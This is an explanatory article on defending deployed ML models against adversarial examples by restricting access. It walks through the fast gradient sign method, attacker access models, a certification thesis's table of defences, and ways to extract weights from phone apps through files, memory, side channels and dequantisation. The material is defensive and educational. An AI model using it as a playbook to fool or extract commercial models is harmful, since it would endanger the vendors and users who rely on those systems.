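# Restricting access to deployed models, devices and datasets as a defence against adversarial inputs

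## What an attacker needs in order to fool a deployed model

Restricting access to a machine-learning model is one way to defend it against adversarial inputs, which are inputs deliberately altered so that the model gets them wrong. The idea comes from ordinary computer security. An attacker who cannot read a system, try it out or see the data behind it has less to work with. How much less is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on whether the attacker has the device that runs the model.

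A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of labelled examples, such as photographs of road signs labelled with each sign's name. The developer then fixes the weights and uses the model on unlabelled inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the deployment stage. A deployed model may run on a phone, on the computer connected to a car's windscreen camera, or in a data centre that answers requests over the internet. Attackers can also corrupt a model during training by planting bad examples in its data, but that is a separate problem, because an adversarial input does not change the model.

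### Adversarial examples

Researchers demonstrated adversarial inputs against spam filters in 2004, according to NIST, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong output. Write x for the original input, as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of every pixel in each colour), and δ for the list of changes. The adversarial example is then x + δ. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for comparing defences, count an attack as successful when the model's answer for x + δ differs from the correct label and δ belongs to an agreed set of permitted changes. The usual set is

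‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ε is the size limit, and ‖δ‖ₚ, the l_p norm, combines the list of changes into one number. It is the p-th root of the sum of the changes' absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and at p = ∞ the norm is the size of the largest change.

For images, p = ∞ is the most common choice, with a limit such as 8/255. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet, reasoning that changes this small should not change the correct label.

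The l_p bound on the size of a change is a convenience, and Croce and colleagues themselves describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A sticker on a stop sign exceeds the bound because it changes a few pixels a great deal, yet a driver can still read the sign. The bound suits text even less. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that harmful output from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt, so it means little to ask how far the prompt has strayed from some innocent original. Even for images, where the bound fits better, they judge robustness within a small l_p bound to be largely unsolved. This is a large part of why access matters, since it would make much less difference who could read a model if no small change could fool it.

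### What the gradient gives away

The gradient is a list with one entry for each input value. Each entry gives the rate at which some output of the model rises or falls when that one value increases a little and all the others stay put. Anyone who has the weights can compute the whole list cheaply with backpropagation, the same procedure that developers use in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

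δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong and that training reduces. θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, and ∇ₓ J for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so the attacker can move every input value by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss, without any search.

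Suppose a toy classifier takes four input values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1.10. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "no stop sign". Because the classifier is linear, the gradient of its score is the list of weights. An attacker can reduce the score by lowering every input that has a positive weight and raising every input that has a negative one. In this example, each input changes by 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

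| Input | Weight | Original value | Contribution | Altered value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.43 | −0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| Constant | | | −1.10 | | −1.10 |
| **Score** | | | **0.20** | | **−0.10** |

Changing each input by no more than 3% of its range lowered the score by 0.03 × (3 + 2 + 4 + 1) = 0.30. This is more than the margin of 0.20, so the model no longer reports a stop sign. An attacker without the weights might try lowering all four inputs by 0.03, but the score would then be 0.08 and the model would still report a stop sign. Of the 16 ways to move each input up or down by 0.03, only two change the answer.

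An attacker can easily guess among 16 patterns, but not among all those possible for a real image. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that if the weights have an average size of m and there are n inputs, the aligned change shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, so with weights of roughly equal size they shift the score by about εm√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, and the aligned change shifts the score nearly 400 times as much as a typical random one.

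In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong. The limit on alterations was large (ε = 0.25), but people could still read the digits. The same formula also fooled neural networks, although for them it is only an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later weakened that explanation by measuring more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The gradient is still just as useful to an attacker, and stronger white-box methods take many small gradient steps instead of the original method's single step.

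### Four things an attacker may hold

Gradients are computed from the weights, which are only part of what an attacker might obtain. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) treat a system as a pipeline in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a label security researchers give to surveys). In a car, for example, a camera captures a traffic sign, software converts the picture into pixel values, the model computes an output from them, and the car stops or drives on. The attack surface is every point at which an attacker can read, query, change or feed data into the system, including its training process. The four things an attacker can gain access to there are the model's internals, its answers, its data, and the path by which inputs reach it.

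The internals are the weights and the architecture, along with the gradients that anyone can compute from them. Reading them is called model introspection.

An attacker with inference access can submit inputs to a model and see its answers, but can't see inside the model. Answers vary in detail. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes between interfaces that return a confidence score for every class, those that return scores for only the top few classes, and those that return only the top label. An attack that needs only the top label is called a hard-label attack.

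The data are the examples the developer used to train and test the model. An attacker who has them, or similar examples, can train a surrogate model to stand in for the target. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradients because they built it.

An attacker needs a path for getting an adversarial example to the model. This is easy to forget because in a laboratory the researcher feeds the model an array of numbers directly. Someone who uploads a file to a website is in much the same position and controls every pixel. Someone who puts up a poster beside a road controls only a small part of the scene, and the light, the viewing angle and the camera also affect the image the model receives.

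Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a thesis on vision systems for uses such as aviation, sorts attacks into three classes by the access they require:

- White-box attacks use the model's weights and gradients, as the fast gradient sign method does. Valentin considers them generally the most powerful.
- Attacks with inference access use only the model's answers. The attacker submits one altered input after another and steers by what comes back, within a query budget: the number of inputs they can submit before someone stops them or they give up.
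- Attacks without access to the target use a surrogate and count on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. This is where the training data are most valuable, since transfer works better the more closely the surrogate resembles the target.

All three kinds of attacker need a way to get their input to the model. The categories are also less distinct than the list suggests. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data as well as the model, and NIST has a "gray-box" category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that combine a surrogate model with queries to the target.

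Restricting an attacker's access does not reliably weaken the attack. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered images so that commercial models would describe a scene the attacker chose. Against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they succeeded up to 97% of the time with a limited number of queries to the target, and up to 93% of the time with none. By contrast, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied published sticker attacks to real signs and drove four commercial car models past them. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, 28 showed no effect, and in the other two the attack worked every time. The experiments differ in almost everything, but the way the altered input reaches the model must account for some of the gap. An uploaded image arrives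 more or less intact, while a sticker has to still work despite changes in distance and lighting, and then get past the car's own software, which in these cars keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it.

Some attackers use simple image edits instead of optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation, so hiding the detector's weights would not have stopped them.

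### The attacker who has the device

Valentin assumes an adversary who has the device running the model and can run the model as many times as they like. Any restriction on access has to be tested against this attacker, since an outsider with only a few queries is easier to defend against in nearly every respect.

The assumption that an attacker has white-box knowledge of the system is demanding but plausible. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of automated lane centring, the attacker gets this knowledge by buying or renting the same model of car as the victim's and reverse-engineering its system. The paper cites a demonstration of this on Tesla's Autopilot. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) assumes the attacker gets white-box knowledge in the same way.

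An attacker who has the device may still be unable to read the model. Wang and colleagues chose an attack that doesn't use the model's internals, partly because commercial sign recognition is closed-source and they knew of no effective way to reverse-engineer such systems in general. Reverse-engineering one manufacturer's product doesn't show that the others can be reverse-engineered too. In an example from Suya and colleagues, the model is on the attacker's own hardware, encrypted inside a secure enclave that protects its weights, but the attacker can query it without limit. A developer may therefore be able to stop the holder of a device from reading the model, but it is much harder to stop them from using it, because the device is meant to be used.

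### Phone, vehicle and online service

How much of this applies depends on where the model runs.

| | Phone app | Camera system in a vehicle | Online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the hardware | The user, who may be the attacker | The owner or renter, who may be the attacker | The provider |
| Who has a log of the queries | Usually nobody but the user | At most the manufacturer, if the car reports back | The provider |
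| Who controls the input | The user | In their own car, the attacker; in a victim's car, the attacker reaches only the scene | The attacker, down to the pixel |

Developers have the most control over access to a model when it runs as an online service. The weights stay in the data centre, every query passes through the provider's machines, and the provider can set rate limits or charge for each request. An attacker may also send fewer queries to avoid looking suspicious. But the provider gives up control over the input, since the service exists to accept whatever customers send.

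A developer who puts a model in a phone app gives attackers nearly everything they need by default. Papernot and colleagues warned in 2016 that reverse engineering models on smartphones could give attackers white-box access. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of AI on mobile devices by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, describes an attacker who extracts the whole model by reverse engineering or by dumping the phone's memory. The user usually controls the input as well. Because the model works without a network connection, the developer may never learn whether or how often anyone queries it.

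Vehicles are unusual because an attack on one has two stages. The attacker prepares on a car they have bought or rented, with direct access to the hardware and no limit on the number of trials. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, the attacker also drives that car along the target road to collect camera frames. The attack itself targets somebody else's car, where the attacker does not touch the computer or the camera and can only change what is in front of the camera. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) counts a misread image as a system-level success only if the error affects the vehicle's behaviour. Preparing an adversarial example on one device and using it on others that run the same model is called a cross-device attack. Phones are also vulnerable to it wherever many of them carry an identical copy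 of the model, so a single purchased device can put all the others at risk.

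## The case for restricting access first

Valentin asked what a regulator could reasonably demand of a neural network before letting it do safety-critical work. The running example in the thesis is a camera that guides an aircraft on a runway. From each picture, a model estimates how far the aircraft is to one side, up to 10 metres either way, and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction, up to 15 degrees either way. If the aircraft is outside those ranges, the model has to reject the picture instead of guessing. Inside them, it has to cope with different runways, unusual light and unexpected objects. The example resembles real projects. In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a report on landing aircraft autonomously with a neural network and a single camera.

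An adversarial example for this model is a picture that shifts one of the two numbers. If the aircraft is on the centreline but the model's output puts it five metres to the left, any system that steers by that number will turn right, towards the grass.

### Taking the attacker's resources away

Valentin first considers how to prevent an attacker from constructing or delivering an adversarial picture, then turns to defences inside the model. Formal proofs of robustness covered too little and took too much computing, and Valentin saw no reasonable general standard for the empirical methods. The thesis therefore leaves both out of its certification requirements and must rely mainly on restricting access.

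The developer should first protect the model's weights by blocking model introspection, because white-box attacks can't run without them. In practice this means obfuscation, which is rewriting the model or its code so that it still works but is hard to read. Valentin asks for a "sufficient level" of obfuscation before deployment but doesn't say how to measure it.

Valentin is more tentative about the training and development data. Restricting access to this data "may be required", but only partly mitigates the attacks that depend on it.

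On attacks that use inference alone, Valentin more or less concedes. They are generally very hard to stop without severely restricting inference itself.

Finally, the attacker must deliver the adversarial input, which in the physical world means changing either the hardware or the objects in front of it. Someone who can reach the hardware can alter the camera, swap computer parts, change the code or break something, and Valentin thinks certification is close to impossible in that case. The operator must therefore keep the adversary away from the sensor and the computer.

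The requirement to keep the adversary away from the hardware seems to contradict the assumption in Valentin's thesis that the adversary has the device. The argument works only for a cross-device attack, in which the attacker studies a different unit from the one in the victim's aircraft. Valentin doesn't draw this distinction.

### The six combinations

Valentin sums up the argument in a table that sets three types of attack against two ways of delivering them. In different words, it reads:

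| What the attacker works from | Attacker changes the scene | Attacker changes the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Hide the model's internals | Hide the model's internals |
| The model's answers | **None: the attack remains feasible** | Keep the attacker away from the sensor |
| No access to the target model | Withhold the training data | Keep the attacker away from the sensor |

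The two white-box cells have the same entry because restricting access works before the attacker delivers the adversarial input. If the attacker can't compute the gradient, it makes no difference whether they meant to paint the tarmac or tamper with the lens. Physical security would also help against lens tampering, and Valentin requires it anyway in the conclusions.

Hiding the weights doesn't rule out an attack by someone who has the device, because they can still run it and work from the model's answers. It only makes the attack harder, by the difference in difficulty between a white-box attack and an attack by inference, which may be large or small.

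If an attacker has no access to the target model, the best defence depends on how they deliver the adversarial input. An attacker who changes the scene needs a surrogate that resembles the target, and Valentin would make the surrogate worse by withholding the data. This helps less if the attacker can find a substitute for the data, and anyone near an airport can photograph a runway. An attacker who tampers with the camera has to reach the aircraft, so denying them access to it stops the attack however good their surrogate is.

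The same physical barrier works against someone who has developed an attack by querying their own unit and now needs to get it into another aircraft's camera. This defence suits airports because they have fences and guards, while a car parked on a street overnight has neither.

The remaining case is an attacker who works from the model's outputs and changes the scene. In the entry for this combination, Valentin only calls the attack "feasible" and gives no remedy. The attacker buys a unit, queries it until they find a pattern that pushes the estimate in the wrong direction, and puts that pattern where the victim's camera will see it. None of the restrictions in the table prevents this, because the attacker doesn't need the weights, the private data or access to the victim's aircraft.

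Querying may not take long. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A camera system that processes 30 pictures a second could process that many in about half a minute. A pattern printed for a runway would probably take many more queries, because it has to keep working as the distance and the light change, but an attacker with no query limit can make them.

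The open cell matters more because Valentin requires neither formal nor empirical robustness for certification. The main remaining protection is run-time checks, such as rejecting inputs unlike the training data, which the thesis demands for other reasons. These might catch a crude pattern, but they are less likely to catch an attacker who can watch which pictures the unit rejects and adjust. NIST reports that two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that later work found detection to be as hard as building a robust model.

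### If nobody is attacking

All of this applies only if there is an adversary. Without one, Valentin argues, a developer need do nothing about adversarial examples. The argument starts from how training works. A learning algorithm looks for the function f that minimises the expected loss

min E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(f(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, y the correct output, L the loss, and D the probability distribution that the examples come from. The theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so each is a separate draw from the same D. An adversarial example isn't a draw from D, because somebody computed it. If the pictures the aircraft takes in service are draws from D, adversarial examples will turn up by chance very rarely or never.

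The premise has some merit. Natural disturbances such as dirt on the lens aren't computed from the model's gradient, so they are very unlikely to reproduce the pattern an attacker would choose. Valentin also cites work suggesting that adversarial examples are inevitable and that resistance to them can reduce accuracy. Requiring every certified model to resist them completely could make some models less accurate on ordinary inputs.

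But an expected loss is an average, and a good average leaves room for bad errors on rare inputs. Papernot and colleagues make this point with a standard result from learning theory:

P( |r(h\*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r is the expected loss, h\* the best function available to the learning algorithm, and ĥ the one it finds. The result means that, with enough training data, ĥ will very probably be almost as good as h\* on average, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input. In the extreme case, a model could be right wherever D has positive probability, wrong everywhere else, and score 100% on a test.

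Aircraft safety depends on those rare inputs. Suppose a model gives a badly wrong estimate for one picture in a million (an invented figure). At 30 pictures a second, the camera takes 108,000 an hour, so a bad estimate would come up about every nine hours of use on average. Consecutive frames from a moving camera are also nearly identical, so a view that produces one bad estimate may well keep producing them for a second or two. A run of bad estimates is much harder for the rest of the system to filter out than a single one.

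Elsewhere in the thesis, Valentin doesn't hold to the other half of the i.i.d. assumption, that the pictures in service come from the same distribution as the training pictures. The training data must cover the full range of positions and angles, but Valentin expects new conditions in everything else, including the runway and the lighting. The thesis handles these with the checks for unfamiliar inputs and with tests of whether the model's stated uncertainty is accurate. The premise is therefore reasonable if read narrowly, to mean that attack-specific defences can wait until there is an attacker. A model can still make dangerous errors without one, so it needs ordinary safety tests either way.

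The premise also requires someone to judge correctly that a product will have no adversary for as long as it is in service. Some products plainly do have adversaries. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. It is harder to tell whether a runway camera has an adversary, and the answer could change years after the certificate is issued.

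An attack may affect a system that the attacker did not target. NIST describes universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most images a model receives, and notes that they also work across different model architectures. A pattern made to fool one camera could therefore fool another that passes by, although this is much less likely with a printed object than with a digital image.

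### Are weights a good secret key?

Security engineers have long objected to protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The most famous is that a cipher must not require secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. This is because many people handle a design, the enemy will capture a machine sooner or later, and hiding a flaw doesn't repair it.

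NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Several masked gradients, meaning they altered the model so that its gradient no longer pointed towards an adversarial example. Researchers got past them by replacing the part that spoiled the gradient with a smooth approximation. Another team circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks to suit them. In both cases the defences left the model about as fragile as before and only made that harder to see. This is why researchers still test with white-box attacks even where a real attacker might never see the weights. NIST says the main reason is to find out how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary.

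A defender of Valentin's approach can reply that the weights correspond to a cryptographic key and the architecture to the cipher. On this view, developers follow Kerckhoffs's recommendation if they publish the architecture, as they often do, and keep only the weights secret. This is partly right, because nobody can guess millions of weights or compute the exact gradient without them. NIST agrees that preventing model extraction can mitigate the attacks that depend on it.

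Still, weights are a poor key, mainly because an attacker doesn't need to know them exactly. A cipher key with one wrong bit decrypts a message into noise, but the attacker on the toy stop-sign classifier needed only the signs of the weights, and not even all of them. With the last sign wrong, the score would still have fallen from 0.20 to −0.04, and the classifier would still have missed the stop sign. Real networks are more complex, but transfer shows that a rough copy is often enough to attack them too.

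Cryptographers also design ciphers so that an enemy can't learn the key by observing a cipher in use, or even by choosing the messages it encrypts. Nobody designs image classifiers this way, because their answers have to be informative to be useful. NIST points out that cryptographic algorithms can have formal proofs of security under stated conditions, and that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no equivalent.

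Model weights are also harder to keep secret than a cipher key because they are much larger. A typical key is 128 bits, or 16 bytes. ResNet-50, a common image model, has about 25 million weights, which take up roughly 100 megabytes at four bytes each. The device needs all of them in usable form every time it processes a picture. A small chip can store a key and never release it, but doing the same for a whole working model is much harder. Many developers encrypt the stored weights, but the device has to decrypt them somewhere to run the model.

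The number of copies also matters, because when every device carries the same weights, one successful extraction exposes the whole fleet. Banks avoid this problem by giving each customer's card its own key, so breaking one card doesn't compromise the others.

Finally, Kerckhoffs required that the people using a cipher be able to change the key whenever they liked. They can do that in moments, but to change a model's weights the developer has to retrain and retest the model and install it on every device. For a certified product, the developer would presumably also have to produce much of the safety evidence again. NIST reports that models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of inputs where the answer changes from one class to another, so a pattern made for the old weights may still work on the new ones.

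Hiding the weights can still be useful. Under Kerckhoffs's rule, a designer shouldn't rely on keeping the design secret, but they don't have to publish it. A developer can test a model as if the attacker had the weights and still hide them to make the attack slower and more expensive. The objection does weaken Valentin's version of the argument, because a framework that requires obfuscation but not robustness relies on secrecy.

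### What standards and law ask for

NIST's priorities are close to the reverse of Valentin's. For attacks with adversarial examples, its 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, lists three types of mitigation that have proved resilient: training on adversarial examples, smoothing the model's answers over many noisy versions of the input, and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or require more computing, and Valentin would leave them out of certification. The taxonomy lists limits on access elsewhere, as ways to prevent model extraction. They include capping the number of queries, watching for suspicious ones, and building systems that leak less through side channels such as power use or timing. NIST warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around these measures.

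MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, has more detail on access. The July 2026 version advises organisations to:

- limit the release of data, algorithms, architectures and saved models that they use in production, or that resemble those they use;
- restrict who inside the organisation can reach the production models and training data;
- make users prove their identity before they query a model;
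- return no more detail in each answer than the application needs, for instance by withholding or rounding confidence scores;
- cap queries per user, account or device, with both short-term limits and long-term quotas.

According to the entry on query caps, attackers can get around them by spreading requests over many accounts or using stolen credentials. Caps may also not help against an attack that needs few queries or runs on an offline copy of the model. The owner of a device that runs the model has such a copy. ATLAS therefore warns that putting models on edge devices, such as phones and cameras, can increase the attack surface, and suggests running them in the cloud instead. This advice suits a photo app, but an aircraft about to land can't wait for a remote server, so the developer of a runway camera has to accept the larger attack surface.

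A case in the same catalogue shows why the advice covers internal access. In 2023 researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 badly configured private container registries, the stores from which servers fetch packaged software, open to the internet. They contained over 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without logging in. Obfuscating the copy of a model on a device does little to protect it if attackers can download the original from the developer's server.

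For Valentin's open cell, ATLAS also recommends using several independent sensors, ideally of different kinds, so that an attacker who deceives one doesn't control the result. This measure is unrelated to access. A pattern on the tarmac that fools a camera won't normally affect a satellite position or a radio signal.

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, providers will have to take measures against adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, among other threats. The article doesn't prescribe particular techniques, so a provider may use access control, robust training or both. A provider who argues, as Valentin does, that a system without adversaries needs no such defences would have to rely on the words "where appropriate".

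Article 15 does not apply yet. High-risk requirements were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, largely because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with some exceptions for public authorities.

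These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the *EU AI Act* amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account, including Article 15. The 2026 regulation extended this to further parts of aviation law. The duty falls on whoever writes the aviation rules and will affect manufacturers only once those rules exist.

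EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is writing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened a consultation on them in November 2025. They build on its earlier *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each domain of aviation.

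In a 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA described the evidence it expects under the heading of AI assurance. This includes robustness testing, which Valentin would have left out of certification. It also includes monitoring of performance in service, controls on how developers collect and label data, and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version of a system is in use. Configuration control applies to the idea of weights as a key, because a manufacturer who replaced the weights after a leak would be putting a new version into service and would have to account for it.

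## Reading a model out of a device, and software that hides it

Valentin's framework requires a developer to keep the weights secret from the device's owner. The weights are stored in a file. When the app starts, it copies them into working memory, and the processor reads them from there for every calculation. An attacker can look for them in the file, in memory, or in the signals the hardware gives off as it works. A developer can hide the file fairly well, but hiding a model while it is in use is much harder.

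### From the app's files

Developers normally ship software as machine instructions, which are laborious to turn back into readable code. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, explain why a model is easier to read than ordinary code. Developers usually ship it as a data file that lists the layers and the numbers in each one, and a separate program, the inference engine, reads the file and does the arithmetic. Most developers use one of a few engines, such as Google's LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), because writing code that runs fast on every kind of chip takes a lot of work. Most of these engines are open source, and their file formats are easy to recognise. An attacker who unpacks an app can therefore often find the model with a simple search and open it with the same free software the developer used.

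SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. It checks pictures for nudity on the phone itself, so the messaging app can blur them without sending them to a server. Guyomard and colleagues found its model unencrypted among the files the service had downloaded.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* that the first survey of readable models, in 2019, collected 211 from 16,500 Google Play apps. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of these models and encrypted 19.2%.

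Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained models. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. The researchers tested for encryption by measuring how random each file looked, since encrypted data, unlike ordinary weights, is nearly indistinguishable from random bytes. About 74% of the apps with models on Google Play left them unencrypted, compared with 34% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

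In a larger count in 2024, Nayan and colleagues examined about 210,000 Android apps and could extract 48.81% of the models from the app packages, or 33.83% if each distinct model counts once, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026).

The newest count, from November 2026, covers models in Apple's operating systems for iPhone, iPad, Apple TV and Mac. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files and fragments and found readable weights in 368 of them, about 32%. This share isn't comparable with the figures for store apps. The other 68% aren't necessarily protected, because the scan counted only weights that it recognised and found no sign of encryption in any of the formats. The scan may also have overcounted slightly, because 43 of the 281 weight files that it classed as readable passed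 the test only on samples in which every number was the same.

Agyemang and colleagues reported three problems to Apple, including a crash, but not the readable weights. Apple replied that none of the three crossed a security boundary. The researchers also compared the 22 iPad models stored in one of Apple's formats with the iPhone versions and found every pair identical, so an attacker could prepare an adversarial example on one product and use it on the other.

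### From memory

Encryption stops an attacker from reading the weights in the app's files, but the app has to decrypt them before it can use them. An attacker who controls the phone can run the app as intended and copy the decrypted model out of its memory. The same method works if the app downloads the model each time and never stores it.

Sun and colleagues used deliberately unsophisticated tools to extract encrypted models from the memory of running apps, and succeeded with 66% of the apps they analysed. Some developers had encrypted a model several times, or had also encrypted the surrounding code, but the unencrypted model still appeared in memory.

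Extracting one model often exposed many apps, because specialist companies sell the same model to many developers. The 18 models that Sun and colleagues extracted appeared in 347 apps, 43% of the apps with encrypted models. The most widely shared encrypted model in the survey was in 81 apps. It performs liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph.

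In a 2021 talk, Sun and colleagues said they had contacted 12 major vendors and heard back from five. Two of the vendors that didn't protect their models had been unaware of the leak or its impact, and another two knew about the impact but had no good solution.

Memory extraction is less dependable than reading an unprotected file. Simple tools failed to extract models from about a third of the apps that Sun and colleagues analysed. Huang, Zheng and colleagues note in their 2026 survey of AI on mobile devices that a developer can make extraction much harder with custom encryption and a custom inference engine, because the attacker then doesn't know what the model looks like in memory.

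### Through side channels

An attacker who can't copy a device's memory, because that requires control of its software, may still learn about the model from a side channel. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, considered an attacker who opens a device and attaches probes to the connections between the processor, the graphics chip and their memory. The probes reveal which memory addresses the chip uses and when, but not the data, so encrypting the data doesn't help.

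Each type of layer reads and writes memory in a characteristic way, but the patterns overlap. Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of the steps in a calculation when they used these patterns alone. They did better with a method from speech recognition, in which the usual order of layers in a network helps to identify an unclear one, just as a listener can often work out a mumbled word from the words around it.

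This recovers the model's architecture but not its weights. The attacker still has to train a surrogate, but can now give it the same architecture as the target, which improves transfer. Hu and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which try to force one particular wrong answer. With the recovered architecture, 75.9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with between 14.6% and 25.5% for surrogates with other architectures.

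Other researchers also report recovering weights through side channels, but few of these results are easy to repeat. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks that work by observing traffic, timing, power use or similar signals, only three of which had public code. They reproduced two of these attacks, compared with three of the four they list on app files and memory. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* surveys attacks that measure power use and electromagnetic emissions, and it also reports practical limitations in common ones tested on a commercial AI chip. An attacker has little reason to use side channels against a typical phone app, but they matter more when protected hardware blocks the easier routes.

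### Getting the gradient back

A model fresh from a phone isn't ready for a white-box attack. The phone only has to calculate answers, so its inference engine usually leaves out backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. Many phone models are also quantised, meaning that the developer has rounded their weights to small whole numbers to save space and time. Guyomard and colleagues give the usual formula:

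w_q = clip( round( w/s + z ), α, β )

Here w is the original weight and w_q is the stored whole number. The scale s sets the size of one rounding step, and z is the whole number that stands for zero. The clip function keeps the result between α and β, for instance −128 and 127. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow.

Neither obstacle removes much information. The file still describes every layer, so an attacker can rebuild the same calculation in software that does compute gradients. It also contains s and z, because the engine needs them, and these are enough to undo the rounding approximately:

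w ≈ s · (w_q − z)

The toy stop-sign classifier had the weights 3, −2, 4 and −1. With s = 0.035 and z = 0, its developer would store them as 86, −57, 114 and −29. Multiplying these stored values by 0.035 gives 3.010, −1.995, 3.990 and −1.015. The signs are all correct, and the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of this classifier's weights.

Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt SafetyCore's model in this way and found no significant difference between the copy's answers and the original's. They inferred the kind of loss used in training from the form of the model's outputs, so they had a loss that an attack could increase. A standard attack that takes many small gradient steps could then make the model miss explicit pictures or flag harmless ones. The researchers work for Skyld AI, a company that sells protection for such models, but their method relies on well-known techniques.

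Zhou and colleagues had already automated the conversion in a tool called REOM, described in *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* (2024). The tool uses ONNX, a common format for exchanging models between programs, as an intermediate format. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. Attacks with the restored gradients succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without them.

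The gap is large partly because the comparison attack was weak. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also describe an attack that trains a surrogate on an app's answers, without access to the weights, and it succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten apps. Restored gradients clearly help an attacker, but the 10% figure understates how well an attacker can do without them.

A second tool, TIM, also reconstructs the code an app uses to prepare the model's inputs and interpret its outputs. An attacker needs this code because an altered picture that fools the model on its own can stop fooling it once the app has cropped and resized the picture. TIM's developers ran it on 1,250 apps and found that 47% were potentially vulnerable.

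### The extraction of NeuralHash

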